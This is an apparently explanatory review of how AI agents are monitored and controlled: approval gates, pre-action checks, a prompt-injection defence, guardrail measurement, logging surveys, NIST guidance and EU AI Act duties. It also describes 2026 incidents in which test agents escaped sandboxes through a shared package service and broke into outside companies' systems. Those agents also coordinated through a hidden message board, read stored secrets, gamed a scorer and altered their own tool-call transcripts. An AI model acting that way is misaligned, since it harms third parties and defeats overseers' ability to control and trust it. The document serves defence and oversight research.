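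On ordinary benchmark tasks, models mostly requested writes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. The models requested at least one write in 71 of those turns and never combined a write with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more writes in 9 of its 52 turns with writes, and Claude never did.

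This habit protects the shop only as long as the model keeps it. When Khan wrote five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as publishing software and telling the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks with multiple actions are common in the benchmark too, where 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two writes. If a shop changes its model, the new one could request refunds and other payments together, even with the same framework.

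Public bug reports offer partial support. Khan found 13 reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, including some of work being repeated after a run resumed and of runs continuing after they were cancelled. Five concerned several approval requests pending at once, but no user described an unapproved action that ran during the pause. Such actions may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

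### An external gate that holds both payments

Khan also built a remedy called SoundGate, a separate process that every action must ask for permission. The tool sends it the number of the run, a key that names the action (such as "refund for order 1182") and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies four rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
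3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it. Otherwise, release it.

In the kettle case, the shop marks both payments as needing approval. The framework still runs the two branches in parallel, but each tool now calls SoundGate before it contacts the payment company, and SoundGate holds both payments. When the manager rejects both, no money leaves. If the manager approves them and LangGraph runs a step again, SoundGate blocks the repeat. The shop must mark both the postage and the refund, because SoundGate releases an unmarked payment at once.

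If every tool waits for a release before it acts, SoundGate guarantees that no action that needs approval takes effect before a person approves it, a rejected action never takes effect, no action happens twice under the same key, and no tool gets permission after a cancellation. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the decision, so if a manager approves $400 for a $40 kettle, SoundGate releases it.

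Proof software confirmed these properties for a model of SoundGate's decision logic. Khan compared the real program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. This is a strong test, but, as the paper says, it does not prove that the program itself has these properties. The checking also exposed two faults in earlier versions, one of which could release the same action twice.

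The 1,200 live runs produced no unapproved actions when routed through SoundGate. To measure the delay it adds, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks in which SoundGate received immediate approval for every write. It released all 20 writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that lasted more than half a minute. In separate load tests, saving each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it, typically took about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a manager needs to decide.

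Complete mediation is harder to achieve, because a tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate makes payments without SoundGate's approval. Khan also ran five of the frameworks under Linux network rules that let a tool reach only SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error that somebody will notice. But a confined tool can't reach the payment company even after SoundGate releases the payment, so a real shop would need a service outside the confinement to send it. The network rules also don't cover actions that work through shared files or memory, which need separate filters.

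The shop also needs to choose its keys carefully. If it generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat. If it uses the order number alone, SoundGate will block a legitimate second refund on that order in the same run. These mistakes can do as much harm as a missing connection, and no proof about SoundGate rules them out.

Khan measured the failures and also built and tested the remedy, so a repeat by somebody else would be valuable.

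### The case for fixing the problem inside the framework

A separate gate is another service the shop has to run, and refunds stop if the gate stops running. The frameworks' developers could prevent many of the failures by changing how the frameworks work, and several frameworks already contain examples of how to do this.

Three frameworks avoid repeating actions by keeping finished work, and others could do the same. Other frameworks could also refuse, as OpenAI's does, to attach a timeout they can't enforce. To close the approval gap, a framework could wait for all approvals in a step before running any of that step's actions, which would make it somewhat slower, or check a record of pending approvals just before each action. Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel has to do one of these or let some actions through. None of the five frameworks did either. LangGraph's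 maintainers had merged a partial fix, but a request for a general one was still open in July 2026.

Cancellation is harder to fix because the framework often can't interrupt code that is already running. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that developers often recommend for such problems. A tool that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and stopped before acting, but one that didn't check in acted anyway. Temporal prevented repeated actions, but it didn't stop a parallel action from running during an approval wait, and its documentation doesn't claim that it would.

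A check inside the application's own process can also use the application's data, as a wrapper can, while an outside gate would need a copy. It is faster too. SoundGate's decision took about 0.3 microseconds when Khan ran it inside the calling program and about 53 microseconds over a local connection. Most teams, though, probably care more that in-process fixes and checks are easy to adopt, since a fix in the framework arrives with the next update and a check can be a few lines of code.

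Each framework needs its own fix, though, and a later version may undo it. In-process checks also remain open to tampering. An outside gate is therefore more useful to a company with several frameworks, or with agents that write and run their own code.

### Simple checks on tool calls

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of in-process checks on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if it breaks the airline's policy, which exists only as text that the model is told to follow. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message, as the kettle refund would.

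Four checks run before each write. One reads the reservation and blocks a cancellation that the fare rules forbid. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent hasn't read. The checks are ordinary code, so they add no model calls. They fail open, meaning that the write goes ahead if a check breaks, which is more suitable for a benchmark than for a system that handles a shop's refunds. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

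Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 points for the gain. A repeat with three times as many attempts on the same tasks gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. So the checks made the agent both safer and more useful, because a forbidden cancellation had usually made the task fail.

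The checks varied widely in accuracy. Across several runs, the cancellation check blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in the correct solution. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but only two of those calls were wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit most of the gain to the cancellation check. Their removal test supports this only weakly, since dropping that check from a set of five lowered success by 2 points. Dropping any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, so a smaller set might have worked better. A team that writes several checks should count each one's false alarms separately.

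Blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same check and failed all five attempts. The checks did work on another task, where a customer gave false details to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts because the check used the database and not the customer's claims. Agents without the checks succeeded in at most one of 16.

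The results come from one domain, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the same policy that the tasks test. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each block, which works as a hint. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers haven't repeated that test. On retail tasks, where the tools enforce the rules themselves, the checks didn't help, and a coding error in one of them blocked some valid requests. If the shop owns its refund service, it should put the rule in that service.

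### Holding an action until there is more evidence

A fixed rule works when the database shows whether an action is allowed, but it is less useful when the action looks normal and only its origin is suspicious. For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions for the refund agent to pay a different account. *Kairos* targets such *prompt injections* by holding an action's effects until a check is complete.

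Its policy first checks where the important values in an action came from. If the account number appears in the user's request or another trusted source, the payment goes ahead. If it came from a web page, the system holds the payment and refers it to a second language model, which reads the task and the record of the agent's actions. The operator can also forbid some actions outright, and the second model can't override those bans.

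On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection cases, attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defence and 2.7% with *Kairos*. Without an attack, the agent completed 82.7% of tasks without *Kairos* and 85.1% with it. That difference is only about two of the 97 tasks in a single run, so it suggests no loss rather than an improvement. Under attack, *Kairos* raised task success from 59.8% to 69.5%, partly because it told the agent to continue with the user's request after a refusal.

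A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve had about the same attack success rate, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when there was no attack. The policy therefore provided nearly all the safety, while holding actions and using the second model together restored task completion. The experiment didn't test those two separately, so it can't show how much holding contributes by itself.

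Holding an action lowers task success when later steps depend on it. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, attack success was 1.7%, compared with 37.8% for an undefended agent, but task success under attack was also lower, at 37.1% compared with 55.5%. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

An attacker who adapted to the system succeeded in 8.8% of cases on a third benchmark. The second model was the weak point there, because it has to read untrusted text to judge it. The second model also increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. The rest of the mechanism adds only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

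None of the attack experiments tested the system at the boundary of a real isolated machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so an adapter passed the name and arguments of each tool call to the monitor. A deployed version would receive only file operations and network requests. It would cover scripts that the agent writes for itself, which checks on named tools miss, but it would have less information about what each action means, so its accuracy could well be lower.

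### Which refusals did the monitor cause?

The tests of the airline checks and of *Kairos* compared agents with and without a monitor. Reports on guardrails, which screen requests before they reach a model, often give only the total number of refusals. That total combines refusals by the guardrail with refusals by the model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guardrail's refusals from the model's own. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. They counted exact copies of that message as guardrail refusals and used another language model to identify the model's refusals. In one test with 100 disguised harmful requests, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the rest. The guardrail therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or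 about 45%.

The share depended heavily on what the guardrail received:

| What the guardrail received | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

The setup in the last row can't occur in real use, since an attacker doesn't supply a plain version of the request. It comes from a testing mistake that is easy to make, because benchmark records often store both versions side by side. The guardrail appeared to lower the attack success rate by 38 to 59 points when it was given the plain request, but by 9 to 20 points when it was given only what the attacker sent.

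The first row shows a gap in coverage. Two text-only guardrails blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but neither blocked any when the same words were sent as a picture, because the image never reached them. For the same reason, they blocked no harmless pictures. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests in both forms. The shop has the same gap if a customer sends a photograph of a forged note from the manager and the monitor reads only the accompanying message, "please see attached".

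The total number of refusals may not show whether the guardrail or the model caused them. With one model, the system refused 91 of 100 picture requests when it had a text-only guardrail and all 100 when it had one that reads images. The text-only guardrail caused none of the refusals in its system, and the image-reading one caused 99. The difference between the guardrails became clear when Zhang and colleagues used a model that usually answers such requests. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with the text-only ones, and 2% with the one that reads images.

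A shop that credits the guardrail with every refusal may therefore switch to a cheaper, less cautious model and lose protection it thought came from the guardrail. The share alone doesn't show how much a guardrail prevents, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring that takes a second test with the guardrail switched off, and counting false alarms takes another test on harmless requests.

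## What the incidents of 2026 show

Staff responding to a real incident have only the monitors that were already running, and they have to work out what an alert means while the activity continues, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the monitors and decide beforehand what counts as a detection. In the incident with the fullest public record, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

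OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

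METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

The sandbox blocked direct connections but did not achieve complete mediation, because the package service could still make connections on an agent's behalf. A network proxy at the edge of a sandbox doesn't remove this risk if the agents can also reach a shared service with its own outbound network access.

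### Who noticed what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool | Something scanning ports inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff allowed to continue |
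| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, after the package service crashed | Signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the service | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it disclosed that day | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool | Unusual calls by accounts linked to the package service | Responders began stopping the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

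On 27 June, the monitoring tool's alert led responders to the right test, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the package service. According to OpenAI, the responders also found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a network scan may have looked like an ordinary part of the test.

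The alert of 5 July came partly by luck, after the agents had used the package service so heavily that it crashed. By then, they had held administrator control for more than a week. Responders blocked the known route to that control, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But the same kind of agent then went back to work on the same test. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

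OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and its significance. An internal team had seen agents use one in late May, and the responders of 27 June had seen it too, but the information hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines the package service ran on. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an agent that holds such credentials might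 be able to interfere with the monitor, which would break Anderson's first condition.

Records from two companies finally connected the events. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Either company would have found it much harder to identify the cause alone.

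### Signals that were missing and signals that people had

No monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI says they didn't run on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

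Other possible warnings were missing too. Many of the research jobs used the same credential for the package service until early July, so the service's records probably couldn't distinguish between their agents by login. Mishra and Sharad describe a similar problem, in which a log can't show whose authority an agent used. The test scores wouldn't have revealed the cheating either, because the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, and METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers.

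The agents also did not report one another. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

Better sensors would have helped with these gaps, but they would hardly have changed the outcome in late May or on 27 June. On those occasions, people had an accurate signal but no clear rule requiring them to stop. OpenAI's new procedure adds such a rule for the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

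Such a rule is practical only if false alarms are rare, since each one could halt an experiment. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the new system.

### A test without the production safeguards

OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure a model's maximum capability, and a model that refused to write attacks would score badly however capable it was. OpenAI therefore switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also ran without the system prompts that customers' agents get and without *auto-review*, in which a second model checks tool calls before they run if they need extra permissions.

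OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. It bases this on several tests that it carried out afterwards:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | The models' outputs in ExploitGym | They would have flagged the high-risk outputs |
| Production system prompt and agent software | A new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym | Such attacks can become more than 100 times rarer |
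| Auto-review | A set of recorded runs from the incident | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Reasoning monitors, as deployed in August | Activity related to the incident | They would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |

These results make it plausible that the safeguards would have helped. METR's staff also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they didn't test them. But OpenAI calls the results for the system prompt and auto-review preliminary, and it doesn't say how many recorded runs it used, how it chose them or how often the safeguards flagged harmless work.

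The omission matters most for the classifiers. An agent taking the ExploitGym test has to break into software, so a classifier for dangerous hacking should flag an honest attempt at the test as well as an attack on Hugging Face. If it flagged both, staff couldn't tell from the flags which agents had left their task. To show that a classifier can distinguish the two, OpenAI would have to report its results on agents that stayed within the rules.

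A system prompt changes what a model tries to do, so the system prompt result isn't evidence about detection. The technical report is also unclear about which product the result applies to. One part attributes the improvement to the production software and prompt of ChatGPT, and another to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Hindsight is a further problem for the reasoning monitors. OpenAI says it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding behaviour like that seen in the incident when it reviewed past runs. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on that incident but could do much worse on a different kind of failure. OpenAI doesn't say whether the version behind the claim of a day's warning includes these adjustments.

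The replay also shows only which recorded actions auto-review would have flagged, not what the agents would have done after being blocked. They would probably have tried something else, as agents did when OpenAI closed their first route to the internet.

Even a correct alert a day before the breach would have prevented it only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had two weeks' warning on 27 June. The claim of a day's warning is therefore as much about how people would have responded as about the monitor.

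OpenAI ran these tests itself and would benefit from a good result, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings but doesn't say whether those included the replay tests. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. An outside group could produce stronger evidence by testing a fixed version of each safeguard on a mixture of harmful and ordinary runs that its developers hadn't seen, and publishing both the misses and the false alarms.

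### What METR and Redwood Research could inspect

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI across three visits between late July and mid-August. They had far more access than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't query it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any more data they wanted.

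The way OpenAI selected transcripts affected how much of the attack the investigators could see. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the activity these covered, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack.

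For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, and in 93 cases they found the exact action that wrote the message. METR concludes that its transcripts came from agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 barely supports that wording, since one miss in 100 could occur even if the true coverage were about 95%. The transcripts contain slightly over 90% of the board activity, because some end early and others lost material when an agent's container was reset.

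This check needs a second record, as does the shop's comparison of its gateway's log with its refund service's log. Here the second record was the board, so the check can't measure activity by agents that never wrote to it. However, OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package service were on the board.

The transcripts were so long, often millions of tokens each, that the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators caught several mistakes in it. One agent overlooked a large part of the data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view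 of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they can't be confident they would have caught it if it had. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but not the ordinary mistakes.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

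METR found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had interfered with the record of its own tool calls. These transcripts show a command or output that differs from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. They found no sign that agents had used the technique to hide a longer series of actions or had managed to change earlier entries, but they couldn't rule out either.

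The agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer. They had read that the test's scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, and they wanted the record to look as if they had solved the problem honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents rarely mentioned deceiving human readers in their reasoning, so the altered entries are weak evidence of a plan to mislead investigators, but they still make the transcripts less reliable.

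The agent had gained control over part of what produced the record. This matters for monitoring because David and colleagues' enforcement theorem requires the monitor to receive a correct description of each action, and these transcripts show that requirement failing in practice. A reviewer who read only the tool calls could have accepted a false one. The agents openly discussed what they were doing in their raw reasoning, which the investigators had but an ordinary customer of a closed model wouldn't.

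The investigators nearly missed this even with the reasoning. An early search for deception didn't find the altered tool calls, which the investigators learned of only during the third visit. Their later search also missed at least one known case, so the 7% figure is probably somewhat too low.

OpenAI says in its technical report that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means different attempts or METR received different logs. The discrepancy also matters for the replay tests, since a safeguard that reads a false record could miss what the model did.

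### The limits of the outside review

METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the signals of late May and the alert of 19 July. Most of the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's detection and response, so METR's report can't explain why the alert of 27 June didn't stop the run. OpenAI's account is the only source on this, and it gives the decision without the reasons for it.

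OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication, and it limited the raw excerpts of reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR marks. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it acknowledges that its awareness of how the report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions during drafting and editing.

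On 25 July, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The two August reports meet part of that request, but researchers who have only summaries and thirty excerpts can't repeat METR's analysis or test their own monitors on the agents' runs.

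### How two other incidents came to light

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected a problem in its own tests on 28 July. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. The first sign was "unusual data transfers" leaving the Institute's systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes them. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began an investigation within an hour, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI declared an incident and ended the tests.

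The Institute then examined 122 runs and found that in 10 of them, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the technical paper's statement that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The attempts began on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. The agents hadn't been told explicitly what they mustn't do online, which makes it harder to tell how far they knowingly broke a rule.

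Anthropic's case involved no alert. The company started reviewing old test transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during misconfigured tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) dates the earliest incident to April and says that Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July. The review therefore took about a day to find evidence that had been in the company's files for up to about three months.

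The victims did not always notice the intrusions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed anything. An evaluator that relied on outside complaints would have missed those two.

### Why the incidents don't give a failure rate

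AISI found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the difference is almost no help in judging which organisation had the safer agents or the better monitors, because the two reviews measured different things. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, in tests that deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic looked for models that had got into real systems, in runs where internet access was merely possible.

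Even within one organisation, the number of known incidents depends on whether anyone has looked for them. On 22 July, the day before its review began, Anthropic knew of no such incidents, although all the evidence was already on file. The public cases are the ones that somebody found and chose to disclose, so nobody can tell from them how many others went unnoticed. All three also come from tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI agent handling a shop's refunds will misbehave.

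The incidents of 2026 don't show which monitors work best. Unusual account activity led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done, unusual data transfers led AISI to do so, and stored transcripts revealed Anthropic's incidents. But reasoning monitors weren't running on OpenAI's tests, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse. A fair comparison would need several monitors watching the same runs, with a separate record of what the agents did.

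A single well-documented case can disprove a general assurance. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably claim that a sandbox isolates agents just because it has no direct internet connection, or that a transcript must be accurate because the developer's own system recorded it. Cases also provide evidence about how people act, which the experiments on monitors mostly lack. Khan tested whether a run stops once somebody orders it to, but on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff didn't give that order, even though they had an accurate alert and had traced it to the right test.

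## What surveys, official guidance and laws say about monitoring records

Investigators of the 2026 incidents could use only the records somebody had already decided to keep. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of how agents produce such records and how researchers analyse them. They searched five digital libraries for terms such as "agent log" and "agent observability", concentrated on major conferences and journals, and found 117 candidates. They kept studies that dealt directly with an agent's runtime records and described their methods in enough detail to compare. They then screened the main venues again and added some recent papers by hand, so the 90 include papers from outside the original 117.

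Only 16 of the 90 are mainly about how to record what an agent does. Most of these put the recording code inside the agent or its framework, for example as a wrapper or library. Four, including AgentSight and Mishra and Sharad's recorder, intercept activity at a boundary, and two of those four also use information from inside the agent.

Recording from inside the agent's framework captures more of the agent's context than interception does. One system in the survey, AgentTrace, stores the arguments and return values of the agent's functions, along with any reasoning the agent writes out. Interception, which AgentSight uses, can capture activity outside the framework, but that activity then has to be linked to the right agent.

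The 16 studies commonly record inputs, results, timings and token counts. Fewer record the agent's reasoning, its permissions, or how one agent's work led to another's. If a log omits permissions, nobody can tell from it whether the clerk's limit or the manager's applied to the $400 refund.

Later analysis can't restore what the log left out. The survey describes a system called Watson that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction might help an investigator, but it is a guess, not a record. Wang and colleagues recommend that structured logs mark which parts are observed and which are inferred. They also warn that converting logs from different frameworks to one format doesn't ensure that a field means the same thing in each.

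Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Most methods in the survey pick out a suspicious step from the log. A system called DoVer also changes the suspected message or plan and reruns the rest of the task to see whether the outcome changes. The shop could do this with the kettle complaint if it used a fake payment service for the rerun.

### Why the count doesn't measure industry use

The 16 studies do not establish that most companies monitor their agents from inside. Researchers publish what is new, and a company that installs an ordinary gateway has nothing new to report. The survey also excluded industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool without enough technical detail. It may therefore include a prototype that nobody uses but omit a commercial product with thousands of customers.

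Wang and colleagues cite one industry survey, published in a 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte. In it, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 21% said they had a mature way of governing them. This suggests that many companies are unprepared, but it doesn't show which monitors they run. Finding that out would require asking a representative sample of companies what they record and where, and preferably checking some of the answers.

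### What NIST heard from practitioners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners about monitoring, mainly about its difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports on three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by topic. The report also draws on 87 papers, made up of an initial 23 and others found through citations and participants' suggestions.

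They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | A question about the refund agent | An obstacle in the NIST report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still refund the right amount? | Correct answers to compare with may be late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operational | Do the model, gateway and payment service stay available? | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies? | Pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy users |
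| Security | Can a forged note make it pay? | A model may behave differently when it is aware of monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer law? | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers fare worse? | A harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case |

Operational and compliance monitoring got less attention than the other kinds in the workshops and papers. That doesn't mean they are less important, because the participants weren't a random sample and the counts reflect what they chose to talk about.

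Several of the obstacles concern where a monitor sits. A model's developer often doesn't know how people use the model unless the businesses that deploy it monitor that use and pass the information on. Those businesses can miss some use too, because staff may put work questions to an AI service through a personal account, which the company's gateway won't record. When many agents run on different machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

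Limited access is another obstacle. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective and the team without access to the training data failed to find it. This is apparently the Anthropic game in which the other three teams succeeded, so the example rests on one team's failure.

Sharing records between organisations is difficult even when everyone is willing. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and according to the report, no central body collects incident reports. One workshop participant didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents that might embarrass them.

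NIST AI 800-4 doesn't solve these problems or specify which monitor an organization should install. The participants complained repeatedly that no trusted standard did so either.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The kettle shop's refund agent would not normally fall into that class, though an agent the shop used to choose new staff probably would.

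Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the system's provider and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on a closed model is the tool's provider, even though another company runs the model. The firm's logs will lack the model's raw reasoning if the model's developer withholds it.

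Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance, some of which may come from the organisations that use it. Those organisations must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

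What an authority can inspect depends on what it asks for:

| Material | Access under the Act |
|---|---|
| Logs | The provider must hand over those it controls after a reasoned request |
| Documentation and training data | Market surveillance authorities get full access where they need it for their task, if appropriate through an API or another remote connection |
| Source code | Only after a reasoned request, and only if other ways of checking have proved insufficient |

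An authority that opens an inquiry will mostly work from documents and stored logs, so it depends on what the provider recorded. It has no permanent live feed from the system. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

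### The promise of employee-like access

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The main American developers also signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out that all of this is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine.

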